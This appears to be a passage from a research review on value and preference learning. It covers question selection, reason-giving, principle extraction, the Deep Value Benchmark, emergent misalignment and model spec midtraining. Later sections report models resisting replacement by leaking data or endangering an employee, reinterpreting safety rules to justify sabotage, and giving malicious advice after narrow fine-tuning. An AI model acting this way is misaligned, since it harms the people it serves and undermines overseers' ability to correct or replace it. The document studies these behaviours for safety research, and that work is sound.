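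Open-ended preferences don't come with a ready-made list of lessons, so *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write the list, discard entries that conflicted with earlier answers, propose questions, and estimate how likely each answer was under each entry. In 20 Questions, GPT-4o identified 86% of celebrities this way, compared with 45% when simply prompted to ask informative questions. When it chose the question with the least predictable answer, it identified 64%. Without the step that discards conflicting entries, it identified 52%.

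In a second test, the models could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films. Choosing questions by expected information gain led to better recommendations, but choosing the question with the least predictable answer was no better than plain prompting. The second row of the table describes this problem, which is probably more common with tastes than with facts about celebrities, because people's answers about taste are harder to predict even when we know what they like. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that also chose questions by information gain and found the customer's preferred product more often.

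### Asking which features matter

A choice between two options yields at most one bit of information, however well the assistant picks them. People can supply more by explaining their choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two options they prefer, which option is better on individual features, and which features mattered. They assume that any feature a person doesn't mention did not matter.

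Suppose our patient says that she picked a family doctor over a brisk specialist "because she explains things". She didn't mention the specialty, so the learner swaps it between the two doctors, keeps her answer, and gets an extra training example in which she prefers a specialist who explains things over a brisk family doctor. That is the most informative comparison in the table above, and the learner has filled in the answer without asking her. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single choice can produce up to 31 extra examples.

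When she doesn't mention a feature, that omission can also be interpreted at more than one level. If she doesn't mention specialty, it could mean that specialty never matters to her, or only that it didn't matter between these two doctors. Peng and colleagues chose the more cautious interpretation and swapped only the values that appeared in the pair.

In tests on pictures of mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell, the method learned accurate scores from fewer comparisons than a learner that saw only choices. These tests used simulated users who answered perfectly, and the method's advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The method also did better on a flight-booking task, in which GPT-4 turned real people's descriptions of what they wanted into lists of relevant features.

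Finally, 36 people answered questions about the mushrooms, 12 for each of three kinds of question, and their answers supported the simulated results. People who described the important features didn't take significantly longer or report more frustration than people who only made choices, but with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A more serious limit is that the participants were applying scoring rules the researchers had taught them, not expressing their own tastes. They therefore knew exactly why one mushroom was better than another, while a patient may not know her own reasons so well.

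### Reasons in people's own words

In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), participants watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot moving past three people towards a star, picked the better clip and could explain why in their own words. GPT-4 matched the explanations to three features: speed, distance to the goal and distance to people. The learner then found the stretch of the clip where the feature mentioned was highest or lowest, and raised or lowered the reward there. For example, if someone wrote that the robot kept well away from people, the learner raised the reward for the stretch where it was farthest from them.

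Twenty people made 400 choices and could give reasons for them, while another twenty made 400 choices without giving reasons. The robot that learned from the first group reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot that learned from the second. In two simulated tasks, where a program gave the answers and got 10% of them wrong, the method that uses reasons learned faster from 200 comparisons than ordinary preference learning did from 400.

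Some of this gain may have come from the researchers, because they chose the three features. GPT-4 contributed too, because about 11.5% of the time it reported a feature that the participant hadn't mentioned. Most of its errors fitted the robot's overall goal described in the prompt, so it was probably filling in sensible reasons. That is harmless when everyone wants roughly the same thing from a robot, but it could hide an unusual preference.

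### Extending preferences to similar cases

An earlier method, from *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022), spreads each preference to similar cases without asking for reasons. The paper starts with 100 short paths through a maze and treats two paths as disagreeing if they are ever more than a fifth of the maze's width apart at the same time step. The learner forms groups of paths that don't disagree, then ranks two groups by how often people preferred a path from one to a path from the other. It applies this ranking to pairs of paths that nobody has judged.

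Extending the preference set turned 100 human preferences into 4,115 and raised accuracy on test comparisons from 0.798 to 0.847. At 200 human preferences, accuracy was about 0.89 with or without the extension, although the agent trained on the extended set moved through the maze better. When the researchers repeatedly collected new paths and retrained, the extension made the agent worse.

The threshold of 0.2 in effect sets the level of abstraction. A larger threshold extends each preference to more paths beyond those people judged. Ward and colleagues set it by hand, but a learner of human values would ideally group cases as people do.

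Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied whether such a learner picks up people's values faster and more safely. Their theory uses Gaussian process regression, which estimates the score of a new action from its similarity to known ones. In the simplest case there are two known actions with scores $y_1$ and $y_2$. Their similarity to each other is $c$, and each has similarity $s$ to the new action. The estimate is

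$$\hat{y} = \frac{s\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + c}$$

Suppose people score shoplifting at −2 and keeping a library book at −1. The similarity between these two cases is $c = 0.5$, and each has similarity 0.6 to keeping a lost wallet. The estimated score for keeping the wallet is then −1.2. A learner that estimates both similarities to the wallet case as 0.1 gets −0.2, which makes keeping the wallet seem almost harmless. If it instead misjudges $c$ by the same amount, as 0 rather than 0.5, it gets −1.8, which is a smaller error. Wynn and colleagues predict that mistakes about how new cases resemble known ones generally do more damage than mistakes about how known cases resemble each other.

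They tested this with bandit tasks, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, receives a score and tries to pick better ones. In over 2,300 simulated runs, they scrambled the learner's similarities to varying degrees. Learners with more accurate similarities needed fewer rounds to find the best actions and chose fewer bad ones. Learners with badly scrambled similarities did worse than a standard method that doesn't use similarity.

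For the main experiments, people judged how similar 50 short descriptions of actions were and rated each action on ten values. Each learner used similarities from a different language model, received 1,000 rounds of feedback on 25 of the actions, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. The table shows how strongly the learners' results correlated with how closely their similarities matched people's.

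| Value | Average score while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average score on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
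| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

For nine of the ten values, language models whose similarities between actions were closer to people's also made better choices among new actions. As the theory predicted, the correlation for morality was higher for similarities between known and new actions (0.77) than for similarities among known actions (0.50). Results also improved when the researchers moved each model's similarities towards people's, which suggests that the similarities themselves matter and that the correlation doesn't just reflect some models being better at everything.

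The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the learners with more human-like similarities chose slightly more bad actions while learning. When nine language models picked the actions directly, the correlation between human-like similarities and average score was only 0.1, perhaps because the models rarely chose anything bad.

Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty was the exception because it depends on each person's abilities. The scores were averages over 20 people, which matters for a value learner because one patient's taste in doctors might behave more like difficulty than morality.

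### Writing the principles down

A language model can also propose the reasons. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) describes one such method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model suggests principles that would explain the choice between a pair of answers. The method groups similar principles, tests them against the whole data set, and keeps a short list that a model can use to judge new pairs. Because each principle starts from a single pair, some are too specific to help with other pairs.

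*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from only 70 preference pairs. A language model writes criteria for each pair, checks whether they lead to the choice the person made, and revises them if not. The method then picks a varied set of criteria, stops when new pairs add nothing, and sorts the set under five broad headings, each with concrete checks. With these criteria, the model Qwen3-8B judged 80.9% of comparisons correctly on the RewardBench2 benchmark, up from 74.4% without them. A reward model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Putting five of the original pairs in the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 72.6%.

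Using two levels helped a little. With the larger Qwen3-32B, headings with checks scored 82.3%, while a flat list of the same criteria scored 81.1%. But a general prompt that experts had written for another benchmark, without using any preference pairs, scored 83.2% with the same model. The criteria may therefore mostly bring out standards for good answers that the model had already learned, at least on this benchmark. The benchmark doesn't test whether 70 pairs can reveal what one person wants.

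In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested whether principles predict new choices in three collections of preferences, including PRISM and Chatbot Arena. A language model given lists of 30 principles from the original method predicted 64.5% of held-out choices. A majority vote among the principles predicted 60.7%, and the two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs, so the predictions depend heavily on how conflicts between principles are resolved. Individual principles were also ambiguous, since two different models that both marked a principle as applicable agreed on which answer it favoured only 72% of the time. Repeated runs of one model agreed 80.5% of the time.

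Many of the principles were either so narrow that they hardly ever applied or so vague that the model using them had to make most of the decision itself. Clifford and colleagues showed a language model where each middling principle had succeeded and failed, then had it rewrite the principle. This raised the majority vote to 64.6%, about the same as the language model's 65.5%, and raised agreement between the two to 78%.

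A learner should check principles against people's choices. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a method that keeps a set of criteria only if it reproduces the human labels. In *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it used criteria it had written for itself. But checking against people's choices, like held-out prediction, can't distinguish between levels when the examples are confounded.

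### Can we trust the reasons people give?

People may not know why they made a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They explained their choices by citing differences that didn't exist.

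Wu ran a similar test with 50 people who compared chatbots' answers. On some trials, the next page labelled the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. One person had picked an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

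The result doesn't show that all reasons are invented. Some people who missed the swap still gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally picked. The page showed only one answer, so people had little else to write about. They also had no personal stake in the answers, and in earlier studies of moral attitudes people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

A learner can't avoid this problem by ignoring people's reasons and trusting their choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot when asked for one.

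The learner can, however, treat a stated reason as noisy evidence. Suppose people name their true reason 70% of the time and the other 30%. If our patient says she likes doctors who explain, the odds in favour of that lesson become 7 to 3. If she instead chose a specialist who explains over a brisk family doctor, the odds would become 7.4 to 1. Peng and colleagues' method adds that comparison to the data as if she had made it, so her reason counts as much as an actual choice. If she gives the same reason after all five choices, the learner adds five such comparisons and the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1. But she may be repeating one mistaken belief about herself, in which case the odds should stay at 7 to 3.

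People are also unlikely to invent reasons at random. A patient might say "She explains things" rather than "I always go to family doctors" because it sounds better, whichever is true. If the patient would say it equally often in both cases, it doesn't help the learner tell which lesson is right.

Even then, the reason a person gives can add a lesson to the list. If our patient says, "I hate it when someone else decides for me", the assistant can consider autonomy, which it might otherwise have left out. It can then offer her the two cardiologists and see which one she picks.

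## Which level do language models pick when the examples leave it open?

If a chatbot can't ask our patient whether she likes family doctors or doctors who explain things, it has to guess which doctor to recommend, and its guess depends on assumptions it acquired in training. Experiments on these assumptions have produced two results that seem to conflict. Models given a person's choices in a prompt mostly learned something superficial from them. But when researchers trained models on bad answers about a single subject, the models began to behave badly in general.

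### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark to measure whether a model learns a value or a superficial feature when the two always occur together in the examples. In one item, a user always picks an AI legal assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives updates only when necessary. The model then has to predict which assistant the user would pick if the one that avoids harm gave updates only when necessary and the one that corrects past errors gave them frequently.

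| | Avoids harm | Corrects past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent updates | Chosen in every example | Offered in the test |
| Rare updates | Offered in the test | Rejected in every example |

The model should predict that the user will choose the assistant with rare updates if it has inferred that the user cares most about avoiding harm, and the other assistant if it has inferred that the user likes updates.

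The benchmark uses eleven values. Six, including justice and fidelity, are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross. The other five, including tradition and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers used GPT-4o to propose superficial features, such as formal or informal address, and kept 20 after crowdworkers had rated them. They combined values, features and settings in 400 ways and wrote ten test questions for each combination. They tested nine 2024 and 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

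| Condition | Predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| All nine models | 30% |
| Lowest model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 23% |
| Highest model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 40% |
| 4 or 5 examples (the paper gives both numbers) | 31% |
| 20 examples | 30% |
| 40 examples | 30% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25% |
| Explicit instruction to follow the user's values | 33% |

Larger models followed the value slightly less often than their smaller versions overall, but more often in two of five pairs. The rate varied more with the value than with model size. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, and they followed fidelity and self-improvement least often.

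### What a score of 30% can mean

These examples are confounded, like our patient's five choices, so adding more can't provide evidence for one lesson over the other. The flat scores from 4 examples to 40 therefore show which lesson the models were biased towards beforehand, not a failure to learn.

The scores also don't show that this prior is wrong, because the benchmark counts the value as the right answer even though the examples don't rule out a user who just likes frequent updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rates.

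The 30% isn't a direct measurement of the prior either, because a model that always picked the likelier lesson could score 0% on one item and 100% on another. Some of the variation seems to come from the items. Pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average, but they would have agreed only about 58% of the time if each had followed the value on a random 30% of questions.

Would people do better? The benchmark's three human studies don't answer this, because none of them gave people the models' task:

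- In the first, 28 people judged whether pairs of options differed in deep values or shallow preferences. They were right 91% of the time for the pairs in the final benchmark, leaving out undecided answers.
- In the second, researchers told 20 people which value a user preferred and asked which option the user would choose. They picked the option with that value 91% of the time.
- In the third, researchers told 21 people which value and feature each option was meant to express. They matched descriptions to options correctly 98% of the time.

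Language models scored 95% and 99% on the last two tasks, so they can apply a value once somebody names it. To compare the models with people on the main task, researchers would have to show people the confounded choices and ask them to predict a swapped one.

The result with explicit instructions is harder to explain as a reasonable prior. The models were told to follow the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences, which removes the ambiguity. A model that couldn't work out the value at all would score 50% by guessing, but the models scored 33%.

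One possible explanation is that the models mistook the feature for the value. The prompt for writing the items banned the names of the values but not the names of the features. An item could therefore mention frequent updates outright, while the reader had to infer that the user wanted to avoid harm. The two also overlap. In one published example, the assistant keeps the user informed at every step to prevent problems. A reader could sensibly conclude that this user wants updates because they prevent harm, choose frequent updates in the test, and be marked as having followed the shallow feature. Step-by-step reasoning may have lowered scores for a similar reason, since the models' 50-word explanations often mentioned the features.

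Small details of presentation can affect such choices too. When examples of a category share both a shape and a colour, people generally assume that shape matters. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) reports that models' choices varied by model and between pictures and text. In text, the models favoured whichever adjective came first. A value learner with this bias might infer different preferences from "a patient, local doctor" and "a local, patient doctor".

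The nine models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. The closest evidence is from Yoon and colleagues' tests of when to apply a preference, described in the first section. All ten models they tested could recall every preference in the user's file, so the errors came from applying preferences in the wrong places. But the file stated those preferences in words, so the models didn't have to infer them from choices.

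### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on good advice about the same subjects didn't have this effect. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it can't just come from losing that training.

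Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether training four open models on harmful answers about one subject affected their answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight unrelated questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and subject, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained on good answers about the same subjects.

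The size principle doesn't favour the narrow lesson "answer medical questions badly" over the broad lesson "answer badly" here, even though all the bad answers concern medicine. The researchers picked the questions, just as the booking page picked the doctors, and Vetter and colleagues trained their models only to predict the replies. Both lessons predict the same bad reply to a medical question, so 5,400 examples leave the odds between them unchanged.

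Including good answers on other subjects in the training examples would be evidence against the broad lesson. Mixing safety data into the training, one of the defences Vetter and colleagues list, works in roughly this way.

### Why training settles on the broad lesson

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas, the kinds of character that a model learns to imitate from the text in its original training (pretraining). Fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the model's error by strengthening a persona that gives bad advice. That persona also does many other bad things, so the model behaves worse in general.

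To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models better aligned. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers. This too produced broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

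Vetter and colleagues traced similar features to web pages about villains and domination. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than any of their fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on the villain texts didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. So a familiar bad character is not enough on its own, and the form of the examples, or perhaps their machine-written style, also matters.

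Other researchers have compared the broad and narrow solutions more directly. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the bad examples equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They didn't find a strong one, though they note that their schedules may not have reached really different solutions. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 22% to 52% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

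Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how far 822 real user questions were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and data, questions further away got less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure overstates how predictable single answers are, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each network. In every data set except insecure code, closer questions were also more open-ended, which might explain some of the pattern in those three.

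Their other tests are a bigger problem for the idea of a single evil persona. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. They also looked for a common direction in the models' internal activity that represents misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

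The two accounts may be partly compatible. Distance helps predict how far a lesson spreads, but it doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice would lead to malice rather than, say, carelessness. Personas could explain that, provided there are several and they are more active on questions like those in training.

Misalignment may also be easier to reverse in some experiments than in others. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported similarly fast recoveries at first, but traced them largely to differences in the length of the answers. Models could still be pushed into misalignment and back repeatedly after the lengths were equalised. It is unclear whether length affected Wang and colleagues' result.

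### Predicting what a trained agent will pursue

Language models go through many stages of training, so it is hard to trace where their assumptions come from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much simpler case. They trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. The reward was confounded because it fit a preference for either crosses or red things. They then offered each network pairs of objects it hadn't been trained on and recorded which one it reached first.

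The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. When Brown and Young trained an agent on a second goal, it kept some of its preference for the first goal's features. Its preference for a feature that both goals shared became stronger, and this held back learning about the new goal's other feature.

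Their method, latent policy gradients, predicts such preferences from the sequence of training goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables and simulates how training would change them. In a simplified version, each feature $i$ has a value $v_i$ and a salience $s_i$, which measures how readily the network learns about it. An object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal $g$ raises the goal's value from $v_g$ to a target $V$, and each of its features gains

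$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_{j \in g} s_j^2}\,(V - v_g)$$

Suppose $V = 5$, both shapes have a salience of 2, and red has a salience of 1. Training on a red cross adds 4 to "cross" and 1 to "red". If the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring starts with a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds the missing 4 points, with 3.2 going to "ring" and 0.8 to "red".

| Training | Value of cross | Value of ring | Value of red |
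|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ring | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 |

The third agent most recently trained on rings, but it still values crosses more. The squared saliences play the same role as the variances in the hierarchical model of our patient, which divided the extra weight between "explains" and "family medicine". The proportions in that model came from other patients' choices, but here they come from the network's design and are unrelated to what the trainer wanted.

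The full method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. With 57 fitted parameters, it described 298 agents better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. It also predicted agents trained on two goals after being fitted only to agents trained on one. But a version that ignored training order did almost as well, so order seems to have a fairly small effect.

The method must be fitted to the behaviour of similar agents before it can predict anything, and it doesn't explain why shape is more salient than colour. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run per agent. The method also treats an object's value as a sum over features, so it can't represent a broader value behind them. Brown and Young haven't yet extended it to large language models, but they hope to.

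### Prompts, weights and familiar concepts

The Deep Value Benchmark put its examples in a prompt, while the experiments on emergent misalignment changed the model's weights. Direct comparisons don't support a rule that prompts lead to narrow lessons and fine-tuning to broad ones, so this difference in method may not explain the different results. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) gave models the same information in both ways. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages. Fine-tuning worked better on material like the training examples, and the two did equally well on unfamiliar material. The models' biases were also similar under both methods, but became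 less so as the number of examples grew.

Nikita Afonin and colleagues found that narrow examples in a prompt can also cause broad misalignment, though the misbehaviour may spread differently than it does after fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues put eight evil answers to open-ended questions in a prompt, the models' later answers became more harmful. In fine-tuned models, the harm decreased for questions further from the fine-tuning data, but in the prompted models it didn't. The eight answers weren't about one narrow subject, so this result doesn't show that prompting and fine-tuning would differ if they used the same examples.

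The tasks also differ. In the benchmark, a model predicts another person's choice when two lessons conflict. In the misalignment experiments, researchers observe the model's own behaviour on questions that the narrow lesson doesn't cover. "Broad" in the experiments doesn't mean the same as "deep" in the benchmark. A model that decides a user likes frequent updates has also generalised, because it applies that preference to new choices. So the results may not conflict. In both cases, the models may have learned whichever concept was easiest to pick up from the examples and then applied it widely. A preference for frequent updates is easier to spot than a concern about harm, and the concept of a villain is already familiar to a model that has read many stories.

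If so, we would need to know which concepts are easy for a model and which it treats as related. People's descriptions of the concepts are a poor guide. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how each model's support for 66 values changed. For example, if a model followed a value in 40% of test conflicts before training and 55% afterwards, training had closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Similarity between the descriptions of two values hardly predicted how much training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when applying the two values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for any such measure.

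These similarities were consistent across the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. A developer might therefore be able to estimate how a lesson about one value will spread to others, even in a model nobody has studied closely, though at 0.45 the estimate would often be wrong.

The evidence that models pick familiar concepts is mixed. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models were less likely to follow values they rated as widely held, with the odds falling 14% for each extra point on a ten-point scale. They were more likely to follow values they rated as distinct from other values, and here the odds rose 25% per point. How widely people hold a value isn't the same as how often it appears in pretraining, and these are only correlations. But they suggest that a concept may need to be easy to tell apart from similar concepts as well as familiar. The villain texts that failed to cause misalignment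 also show that familiarity isn't sufficient.

Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning a model on the benchmark's confounded choices and asking it the same swapped questions, as Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest for future work. They could also test a version of the items that states the values as plainly as the features. If fine-tuning alone raised the score, the learning method would matter, whereas a rise from plainer wording in the prompt would mean the models had mostly failed to notice the values. Developers could also change the prior, for example by training on documents that explain the intended lesson, which the next section discusses.

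## Does teaching a model the reasons change how it generalises from examples?

An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie might favour affordable things, or American things, or just cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two language models on documents that explained such cheese preferences, with a different reason for each model. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations expressing those preferences, and the models ended up with different values.

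AI developers write documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They usually teach a model the content by fine-tuning it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document describes. Li and colleagues add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, which they call model spec midtraining. In this stage the model trains on many machine-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

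The cheese experiment used two specs. One attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other to a liking for American culture. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, were each trained on documents about a different spec, then on the same conversations about cheese. The affordability model then preferred cheaper items in subjects the conversations hadn't covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The pattern held on average over four training runs.

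Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended value less often than models trained on both. So the conversations helped, even though they don't distinguish a preference based on price from one based on country.

### Why the documents and the examples both matter

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an assistant either has no preferences of this kind, prefers certain cheeses but nothing broader, prefers affordable things, or prefers American things. An assistant with no preferences picks each cheese half the time, so the probability that ten choices in a row fit the pattern is 1/1,024. For each of the other three possibilities, it is 1. Suppose also that the affordability documents multiply the odds of a preference for affordable things, relative to each other possibility, by 20.

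| Training | No preferences | These cheeses only | Affordable things | American things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ten cheese examples | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Documents | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Documents and examples | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The examples almost rule out an assistant without preferences, but they make affordability and America equally likely, and both much less likely than a plain taste in cheese. The documents favour affordability, but an assistant without preferences remains the most likely explanation. Affordability becomes the most likely only when the model has both the examples and the documents. More cheese examples wouldn't change the odds of affordability against America or a plain taste in cheese, just as more examples made no difference in the Deep Value Benchmark.

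The numbers are invented, and a neural network doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Documents that praise affordability at length may also teach a model to favour cheap things directly, without examples. But if that were the whole effect, the documents should have worked as well without the cheese.

This method helps a value learner only if somebody knows the right reason before writing the documents. Both specs worked, so a model given the wrong explanation would presumably learn the wrong value just as readily. A developer knows which lesson the examples are meant to teach, but the assistant has only our patient's five choices, and training it on documents about her love of autonomy would assume what it is meant to learn. It could instead be trained on documents about what patients in general care about. These would serve the same purpose as the learned prior in a hierarchical model, and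 they would mislead the assistant in the same way if she were unusual.

### An agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, known as agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The tests were out-of-distribution because the fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, whereas the agent had to use tools, work through long material and find the opportunity by itself.

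The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust the thought that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The strongest alternative tested was fine-tuning the model on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents.

| Share of tests with harmful behaviour | Original model | Examples with reasoning | Documents, then examples |
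|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents helped Qwen2.5 a great deal and Qwen3 modestly, as Qwen3 had already learned most of the lesson from the examples. For both models, training on the documents and then on examples without reasoning also worked better than training only on examples with reasoning. This could help developers who would rather not train directly on a model's reasoning, since that may make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

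The advantage shrank when there was much more fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples for a similar result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many if the examples had no reasoning and a tenth as many if they did. These comparisons don't count the documents as training data. With the largest sets of examples, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful behaviour without the documents when the examples included reasoning, so the test couldn't show which method was better there. The results come from a single training run for each condition.

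A Bayesian learner would show the same convergence if its examples contained some evidence about the intended lesson, because with enough of that evidence the prior stops mattering. Examples with written reasoning contain such evidence, since they state why the assistant acts as it does. This may explain why fine-tuning caught up when the examples included reasoning.

### Bare rules, rules with reasons, and more rules

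People who write specs disagree about whether to rely on rules or values. One argument for values is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do when no rule applies. The argument for rules is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, while a longer list of rules covers more of them. Li and colleagues point out that developers have mostly settled the question by philosophical argument, and they tested it with their method.

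Three specs shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. The amount of training was the same for all three.

Both additions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. Reasons did more to prevent policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The table shows how often policy misuse occurred.

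| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

An agent could, for example, read a rule against letting unsafe systems run as a reason to sabotage its replacement. That reading no longer makes sense if the spec explains that people need to be able to correct a mistaken AI. A list of subrules excludes it only if somebody anticipated it. But every spec in the experiment included the five rules, so the result supports explaining rules and doesn't support replacing them with values.

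### One general principle against many specific ones

An older experiment, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), came closer to testing general principles by themselves. A language model compared two answers using a written principle, and its choices then trained a reward model. The specific principles targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation, with four principles for each trait. The general principles were nine variations on doing what is best for humanity. In one comparison, the questions and answers were identical, so only the principles differed.

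The largest reward models had 175 billion parameters. General principles did slightly worse than specific ones on tests of the targeted traits and closely related ones. They did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this is because the trait is less obviously linked to the good of humanity.

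General principles did better than specific ones on harms that nobody had targeted. One test used 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. The general principles beat both the specific ones and a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. When Kundu and colleagues trained an assistant using the reward model based on general principles, crowdworkers found the assistant almost as harmless as one trained against particular harms.

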